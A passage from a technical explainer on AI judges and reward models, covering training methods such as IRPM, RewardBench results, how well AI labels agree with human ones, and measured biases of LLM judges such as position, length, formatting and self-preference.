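Suppose the judge gives the preferred response scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5 (average 6.5) and the rejected response scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4 (average 5.5). The preferred response's 5 earns −1 because it is below the rejected response's average, and the rejected response's 7 earns −1 because it is above the preferred response's average. The other six scores earn +1. The judge becomes less likely to repeat the critique that undervalued the better response or the one that overvalued the worse one.

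The researchers also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, which averages σ(s_preferred − s_rejected) over all 16 combinations of scores, but training collapsed. This reward keeps rising as the gap between the scores widens, even when the order is already right, so the scores drifted towards the extremes. With rewards of +1 and −1, moving a score further does not raise its reward once it is on the right side of the other group's average.

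In their best version, Song and colleagues supplemented binary preferences with human ratings of how much better each preferred response was. They dropped pairs with small differences and required a wider gap in scores when the difference was large. They tested a judge with 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which measures whether judges detect small errors and resist the influence of style. Its average accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 70.7% without these two refinements and 67.6% before any training. About half of the improvement therefore came from binary preferences alone.

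With the same 21,000 pairs and the same starting model of 32 billion parameters, a Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 71.6% on the two tests, IRPM 77.1% and a pairwise judge 77.7%. IRPM was thus nearly as accurate as the pairwise judge, and it saved time during reinforcement learning:

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
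| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1, a pairwise judge | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM took longer to train than RM-R1 but needed less time overall, 129 hours compared with 168. A developer who uses the same judge to train several policies would save more time.

Scoring responses separately can produce ties. The 32-billion-parameter version gave both responses the same score on 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight scores per response cut this to 0.47% and raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but took eight times as much computation. The scores are most reliable for ranking answers to a single prompt because training compares only responses to the same prompt, so a 7 for a poem does not necessarily mean the same as a 7 for a proof.

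### What RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure

In *RewardBench*, the worse response in a pair often has a subtle flaw that a person can verify, such as a bug in a program or a false statement.

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it. In five of its six categories, a judge has to pick the one correct response from four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the chance that a judge saw them in training.

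The categories are factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Focus tests whether a judge detects when a response strays from the question. Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, a judge should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the correct ones.

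The best result for each type of judge in the published comparison was:

| | Reward model: Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained LLM judge: LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted LLM judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
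| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |

A reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, although Gemini scored 12 points higher in mathematics. These results are from 2025. Much stronger general models have since appeared, so a prompted judge might now come first.

How much a high benchmark score matters depends on how the developer will use the judge. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling with 16 candidate answers per question, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, provided the reward models came from the same model family as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Reward models from a different family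 often failed to improve the policy even when they scored well. The researchers therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results in training.

### Choosing a type of judge

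| | Prompted LLM judge | Reward model | Trained LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar prompts | Usually lowest | High | High |
| Accuracy on new kinds of prompt | Often good | Depends heavily on training data | Often good |
| Cost per label | Higher, especially with reasoning | Lowest | Higher, especially with reasoning |
| Explanation | Written | None | Written |
| Changing the criteria | Rewrite the prompt | Collect new labels and retrain | Rewrite the prompt, if the judge has learned to follow criteria |

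The evidence is mixed on which generalises better to new kinds of prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. But *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes plain Bradley-Terry models that beat generative reward models on seven benchmarks after training on 26 million pairs. People verified some of the labels, and language models followed their guidance to select and label the rest. A possible explanation is that a reward model needs examples of many kinds of prompt, while a judge that reasons can rely more on what it learned as a language model. If so, a developer with a small dataset would do better with a trained LLM judge, while one with a very large dataset could train a reward model that is just as accurate and takes less compute to run.

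Written critiques make errors easier to find, because a developer can read one and see that the judge misunderstood the question. With a reward model, the developer has to alter the response and see how the number changes. Song and colleagues checked whether IRPM's critiques matched its scores by having GPT-5 estimate the scores from 2,000 critiques alone. The estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the real scores. This is good evidence that the critiques and scores agree, but weaker evidence that the judge chose each score for the reasons it gave.

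A trained judge can also keep the flexibility of a prompted one. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained an LLM judge on human preferences and taught it to follow written principles. These principles guided the policy's behaviour on topics such as safety and the model's own identity without the need for new preference data.

### What developers report using

Technical reports from NVIDIA and DeepSeek describe moving from plain reward models to judges that generate text, but two companies don't represent the whole industry.

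For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used GRPO to train a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters as a judge. It compares two responses, scores each from 1 to 5, and rates the difference between them on a six-point scale. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged them in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Every response appeared once in first position and once in second, to offset any preference the judge had for one position. A response's reward was the average of its two scores, and the rating of the difference broke ties. One drawback is that the reward may depend on which neighbours a response has.

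Later NVIDIA models arranged the comparisons differently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports comparing all pairs of responses to get a better training signal, although this takes more computation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares every response with a fixed one from another model, Gemma 4 31B, so each response needs only one comparison. It also replaces the overall score with the average of separate rubric scores. Its judge was trained with a penalty on long reasoning, which made policy training substantially faster.

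In DeepSeek-V4, the policy acts as its own judge. The report on its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), presents no new training algorithms and attributes essentially all of the improvement to better data and practice environments, including many more tasks whose answers a program can check.

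## How well do AI labels stand in for human labels?

A developer who wants to replace human labellers with an AI judge can have people label a sample of the same responses and count how often the judge agrees with them. A more direct test is to train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then compare the two policies. This test needs two training runs and a large set of human labels, so most of the published evidence is about agreement.

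### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. If nearly every response in a sample is safe, two labellers who call nearly everything safe will have high raw agreement, even if they pick out different responses as unsafe.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce if both labellers kept their usual proportions of each label but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose a person and a judge label two batches of 100 responses:

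| | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | They disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the responses unsafe | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| A tenth of the responses unsafe | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |

In the second batch, the person and the judge each call 90 of the 100 responses safe, so their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their raw agreement is 84%, even though the judge caught only 2 of the 10 responses that the person called unsafe.

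*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a low κ on two of the properties its judge labelled, although the judge and the human labellers usually agreed. Nearly all the labels for these properties were the same. A low κ on such a sample may mean that the judge misses the rare label, or only that the sample has too few examples of it to tell. The remedy in both cases is to collect more examples of the rare label.

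For a pairwise comparison with the responses in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so 80% raw agreement gives a κ of about 0.6. For scores, researchers often use a weighted κ that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a 5-point scale, confusing a 4 with a 5 counts one sixteenth as much as confusing a 1 with a 5.

### The human ceiling

People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students scored 100 responses from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They gave the same score on 56% of responses (κ = 0.43) and were within one point of each other on 95%. GPT-4.1 matched one student's score on 80% of responses and the other's on 62%.

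A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other isn't necessarily better than they are. Researchers often combine several human labels into a majority or median label, compare the judge with that, and set the result beside the agreement between individual people. This flatters the judge. Suppose three people and a judge each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of the people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

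0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time, because one person's mistake is usually outvoted. The judge therefore agrees with the majority more often than the people agree with each other:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.74

The judge appears to be six points better than a person, although all four are equally accurate.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison fairer by measuring each human rater against the median of the others. They reanalysed three earlier studies of judges for software tasks: summarising code, describing a change to a program, and rating how readable code is. In all three, the original study's best judge fell below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

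Some AI judges had seemed to outperform people on the items that people disputed most. He et al. tested this by putting a human rater in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo in rating how adequate the content was. Researchers had selected these items because particular raters disagreed about them, which guaranteed low agreement for those raters but not for anyone who played no part in the selection.

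Human raters often disagree with one another. Six people rated how well 400 messages described changes to a program, and all six gave the same score on only 8.5% of them. When nine students rated readability, their agreement was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two raters. When people agree this little, comparing a judge with them can't show whether the judge is good. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that researchers who study generated text have never settled what counts as a human judgement or how to collect one, so two studies that both report "agreement with humans" may measure different things.

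### From MT-Bench to REIFE

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in an influential 2023 study. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), they found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, tested whether this holds on other data. They had 38 language models choose the better of two responses in four datasets with human labels, using a plain prompt and both orders of the responses. Three of the models show the range:

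| Dataset | Agreement between people | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (ordinary instructions) | 90% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (misleading pairs) | 95% | 84.5% | 83.1% | 36.4% |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 81% | 79.8% | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| InstruSum (summaries with specific requirements) | 100% | 81.3% | 79.6% | 63.5% |

On MT-Bench, the better judges already agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, so the dataset could no longer show much difference between those judges. InstruSum leaves more room to distinguish them, because Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all the human labellers agreed, and the best judges still got nearly one in five of these wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing on the misleading pairs, so their misleading features must have led it to the wrong answer fairly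 consistently.

The researchers also combined 25 open models with 15 protocols (procedures for prompting a judge) to make 375 judges. Seven protocols did significantly better than the plain prompt. The protocol with the best average has the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them, but it ranked only seventh when the researchers paired each protocol with the model that suited it best. The long prompts from three popular benchmarks averaged 59.4% to 64.8% across the open models, compared with 66.2% for the plain prompt.

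The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of protocol. With the plain prompt, average accuracy ranged from about 50% for the weakest models to 85.7% for GPT-4o, and the ranking of the models was similar across protocols. Weaker models gained the most from better protocols. A developer with a limited testing budget would therefore do better to try several models with one reasonable prompt than several prompts with one model. The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are stronger.

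### Agreement by kind of task

AI judges in 2026 agree well with people when checking facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate students sorted answers to factual questions into three categories. They agreed on 90% to 93% of answers, with κ between 0.82 and 0.88. The judge ranked the four tested models in the same order as the students, but it rated slightly more answers as complete for all four, by 1.4 percentage points on average.

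AI judges can also agree with people on specialist tasks as well as people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared AI judges with five experts on three measures of how well models discover scientific laws. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether responses violated a rubric for undesirable behaviour. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers a less clear-cut task, classifying what a model does with its original claim after a user disputes it.

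| Task | κ, judge with people | κ, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific laws, three measures | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Rubric violations | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| What happened to a disputed claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Similar values of κ can hide a judge's errors on items that people find clear. The judge in the last row appears almost as reliable as a person, but when two people chose the same one of four categories for an item, the judge chose that category only 44.9% of the time. The figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four categories to whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

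Results also vary widely within a single field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed ten medical studies that reported κ between judges and experts, and found values from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 when it checked medical concepts but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. A judge that does well on ordinary examples may miss the errors a developer most wants it to catch.

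*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Gemini's κ with the human consensus was 0.75, Qwen's 0.68 and Kimi's 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone, which fits Kohli's finding that a panel rarely beats its best member. For individual criteria, the panel's κ ranged from 0.97 for missing referrals to 0.34 for embellishment, which takes more interpretation to judge than whether a reply refers the user to help. A developer who looks only at the overall κ would miss how poor the embellishment labels are.

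### Judging research proposals

Some judgements depend on things that nobody can check yet, such as whether a line of research will work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The revised preferences they held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

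Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. More careful reading would not have settled the 23% of cases in which they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty.

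For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences where the two scores were at least two points apart. They estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the lowest-scoring model matched about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the order of the models is uncertain, but the gap between the best model and the experts is large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

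The models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. It also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

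A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. The commenter also noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The benchmark is better evidence about quick judgements than about careful review. The early figure of 53% matters at least as much for training data, because a single expert's labels on unfiltered pairs like these would be close to random.

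### Random and systematic errors

A judge's rate of agreement with human labels measures how often it errs, but not how its errors are distributed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses, and the longer response is better in 800 of them. A judge that errs at random on a fifth of the pairs and a judge that always picks the longer response would both make 200 errors, but the second judge's errors would all be on pairs where the shorter response is better.

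| | Right when the longer response is better (800 pairs) | Right when the shorter response is better (200 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Always picks the longer response | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Both judges are right 80% of the time, but a reward model will learn different things from them. The first judge's labels favour the better response four times out of five in both columns. With enough similar pairs, the reward model can still learn to rank the better response higher, although the gap between the rewards will be smaller than it should be. If it is trained on the second judge's labels, it will learn to prefer longer responses, no matter how many labels it gets.

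*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With the standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B erred only by being too lenient. It accepted every proposal that the experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that rejection rate to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound proposals.

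If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, a little arithmetic can correct an average. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, and passes half of a new batch. If s is the share of good responses in the batch, then

0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.5

which gives s = 0.4, not 0.5. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a fuller method along these lines, and allows the error rates to differ between types of response. This works well for evaluating a finished model. It is less useful for labelling training data, because it corrects the total without identifying which responses the judge got wrong.

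### Policies trained on AI and human labels

The best-known direct comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of label on summarising Reddit posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on human preferences and another on the preferences of an off-the-shelf language model, then trained a policy against each. Human evaluators compared the policies' outputs with those of a baseline that had only learned to imitate example answers.

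| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpfulness: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmlessness: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The baseline's responses were harmless 64% of the time. In direct comparisons of summaries and helpful answers, evaluators preferred the two trained policies about equally often. AI labels still improved on the baseline when the labeling model was no larger than the policy.

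These results are good evidence that AI labels could replace human ones on these tasks, with the models of the time. But the human labels contained errors, so equal results do not show that either set was accurate. The human evaluators may also share some of the judges' preferences, such as a liking for longer summaries. If so, their verdicts would not reveal this bias. Ordinary people can give a reasonable opinion on these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about labels for research proposals, on which even experts barely agree.

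Later work has mostly mixed the two sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on preference data that people and language models curated together. One with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs in a private test, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 72.1% and GPT-4o at 74.3%. The developers also trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against one of their reward models. These policies did better than those trained against earlier reward models of similar size, and better than the official versions of the two models.

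The comparison supports the mixed approach, but it can't show how much the human labels contributed, because the earlier reward models differed in more than the source of their labels. A controlled test would have people, a judge and a mixture of the two label the same pairs, and keep everything else the same. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of pairs can't replace this test, because Raychev and colleagues found that the most accurate judge does not always produce the best policy.

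### How many human labels a judge can save

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes using a judge to supplement human ratings instead of replacing them. The judge rates every response, and people rate a random sample. The researcher measures the average difference between the judge's ratings and the human ratings on that sample, then corrects the overall result by that amount. The corrected result is right on average even if the judge is biased, and a better judge makes it more precise.

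The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the human ones. If judge labels are almost free, then in the simplest case the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to 1 − ρ² times the original. Suppose half of the responses are good, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both good and bad ones. The correlation is then 0.6, and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a study that would have needed 1,000 human labels needs 640. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the correlation is 0.9 and the study needs 190.

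A judge at 80% therefore saves only about a third of the human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge exists for them.

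These savings apply to measuring an average, such as the share of good responses a model writes. The same study design assigns more human ratings to the types of response on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly, which suggests that people labeling training data should also concentrate on those types. In the test on psychosis, for example, people could leave missing referrals to the judges and label embellishment themselves. To decide which criteria to leave to the judges, a developer needs enough human labels to measure agreement on each criterion separately.

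## Which biases do AI judges have, and how large are they?

An AI judge is biased if a feature of a response, or of the prompt around it, changes the verdict without changing the response's quality. Researchers isolate a bias by building pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, such as the same answer with and without bullet points. Since neither response is better, an unbiased judge should declare a tie or pick each version equally often.

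Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran tests of this kind on five LLM judges and compared nine ways of running them, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The study measured each bias as

P(judge picks the response with the feature) − P(judge picks the other response)

A judge that picks the formatted response on 80% of pairs, the plain one on 10%, and declares a tie on the rest scores 0.70. A score of 0 means no lean either way. With the plain prompt, the results were:

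| Judge | First over second position | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 0.04 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | at most 0.04 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | at most 0.04 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | at most 0.04 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | at most 0.04 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Markdown is a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

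### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Soumik tested for it by putting the same response in both places. This test is easy to pass, because a judge can detect that the two texts are identical and return a tie. Position can have a larger effect when two responses differ but are close in quality.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on real pairs from MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias should therefore choose the first position half the time. The gap between that rate and 0.5 ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no bias on identical responses. If Flash declared no ties, it chose one position 62.5% of the time and the other 37.5%, which would be 0.25 on Soumik's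 scale.

Some recent models also had a noticeable bias. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning for these tests, so the results might differ with it on.

A judge can also be sensitive to order without favouring either position overall. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and reverses its verdict on 20 of them. If it always chose the first position on those 20, it would choose the first position in 120 of its 200 judgements, a position bias of 0.10. If it always chose the first position on ten of them and the second on the other ten, the bias would be zero, but 20 labels would still depend on the order.

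Researchers therefore also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. Earlier studies found rates of 25% to 50%. Norman and colleagues measured 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder pairs. *Judging the Judges*, an earlier study by Shi, Ma and colleagues with the same title as Soumik's, covered 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. It found that the difference in quality between the two responses also affects position bias.

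Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, but its repeatability was 0.992 out of 1 because it kept choosing the same position.

The standard remedy is order swapping. The developer asks the judge twice, with the responses reversed the second time, and keeps the verdict if the judge picks the same response both times. Otherwise, the developer can record a tie, drop the pair, or average the judge's probabilities from the two orders, as Wang and colleagues did.

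Whether it helps to record a tie when a judge contradicts itself depends on the data. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, 24% of which people had called ties, it raised agreement with the human labels for all five of Soumik's judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one response is always better, it lowered accuracy for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of this loss occurs because the test always marks a tie as wrong, while a single verdict would be right about half the time, since one of the two contradictory verdicts is right.

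A developer who drops these pairs from a training set loses data but adds no wrong labels. The remaining pairs are easier on average, so the reward model trains on fewer close calls. Averaging the probabilities keeps the pair, often with a label near 0.5, which trains the reward model to give the two responses similar rewards. That is correct if the responses are about equally good, but misleading if one is clearly better and the judge failed to detect it.

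### The order of a rubric

Even a judge that scores one response at a time may be sensitive to the order of the scores in its rubric. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a rubric that described each score from 1 to 5. They listed the descriptions in ten different orders, with each score appearing twice in each place, so an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time.

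On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each about 20% of the time. In a rubric that lists scores from 1 to 5, a bias towards the last option would raise scores.

When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. A criterion's average score differed between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions by 0.21 to 0.53 points on the 5-point scale for most judges and datasets, and by 0.80 points in the most extreme case.

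Shifts of this size can change which response ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, first with the rubric in a fixed order and then with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Bias towards one position can't be the only cause, since GPT-OSS-120B had very little of it and its top choice still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of the changes may come from averaging, which can separate responses that tie under a single order.

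Telling the judge to ignore the rubric's order reduced the measured bias by only 1%, and having it check the rubric step by step reduced it by only 8%. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it by 34%. Averaging scores over different rubric orders brought them closer to human scores, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten orders, and five gave 87%, while asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, so a developer can shuffle the rubric a few times and average the scores.

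### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer responses regardless of what the extra words add. Longer responses are often more complete, so choosing them does not by itself show bias. Soumik used two sets of answer pairs to separate length bias from a preference for completeness. For the first set, a language model lengthened 50 short answers without adding facts, increasing the average from 64 words to 178. For the second, a program cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was more complete.

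In the second set, all five judges recognised the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. In the first set, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers short answers, while Llama's +0.44 is a net difference of 22. The test is flawed because the longer response was not always the padded one. In 16 pairs, the rewritten version came out shorter than the original, and Soumik counted the original as the longer response.

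Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But they used ordinary MT-Bench pairs, where length and quality can vary together. If the longer answers tended to be better, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation, so a value near zero is hard to interpret. They also caution that they used only one prompt. Soumik's test is smaller but more direct, and it gives developers good reason to check the particular judge they plan to use.

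None of the remedies that Soumik tested reduced length bias in all five judges, and some made it worse. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's bias from −0.04 to +0.26. Combining reasoning with a rubric and showing the responses in both orders raised Llama's bias from +0.44 to +0.56 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.40 to +0.32. Reasoning may increase the bias in some judges because they list more merits for the longer response.

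The MT-Bench results of Shi, Liu and colleagues suggest that instructions to mark down needless length may also overcorrect. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced another approach for the AlpacaEval benchmark, which adjusts a model's overall win rate for length after judging. This helps rank finished models, but it doesn't correct the labels on individual pairs. For training data, a developer could instead choose pairs whose responses are similar in length, so that a judge's preference for length has less effect.

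### Style and formatting

Style bias is a preference for a way of presenting content, independent of the content itself. Soumik tested one form of it by showing judges 50 pairs in both orders, each pair with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, and their style bias was far larger than their position bias.

The preference for markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown for every mathematics pair, but on creative writing Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to 0. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow, so some of this preference may be reasonable.

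To test whether people share the preference for markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. Together they preferred markdown 57% of the time, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, close to chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people are too few to show what readers in general prefer, but the upper end of the margin of error on their 57% is only about 70%, well below the rates for both Gemini models and Claude.

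Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude, but style bias was still larger than the other biases in the study. Soumik recommends converting both responses to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting, but tested neither. Converting the format should remove the cue entirely, but it would be a mistake when the format is part of the task, such as when the prompt requests a table.

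### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. The simplest test counts how often a judge picks its own response over another model's, but a strong model may do so because its response is better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separated the two cases by comparing each judge with a gold judge. Write δ for the difference in quality between the judge's own response and the other one, and b for the judge's bias towards its own. In the Bradley-Terry model, an unbiased judge picks the first response with probability σ(δ), and the biased judge picks it with probability σ(δ + b). The measure of self-preference is the difference, averaged over all questions:

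σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

If δ is 1 and b is 0, the judge picks its own response 73% of the time, which is the correct rate, so the difference is zero. If δ is still 1 but b is 0.5, it picks its own response 82% of the time, about 9 percentage points too often.

Nobody can observe δ directly, so the researchers used the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judge. When Qwen2.5-72B's responses were compared with Llama-3.1-70B's, the gold judge gave Qwen a win rate of 54.5%. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, which suggests that it slightly underrated its own responses. Without the gold judge, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because Llama gave it only 50.0%.

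The gold judge is a group of AI models with its own biases. It agreed with people on 74% of 100 pairs, and it gave the stronger of two Llama models a win rate of 66%, while people gave it 63%. A self-preference of 2 or 3 percentage points is therefore too small to mean much.

Larger judges had less self-preference. Against responses from Llama-3.1-70B, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters favoured its own responses by 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion by 2.1. Some of this difference probably reflects guessing. If the smaller model picked at random, it would appear to have a strong self-preference, because its responses would win half the time against a far stronger model's, much more often than they should.

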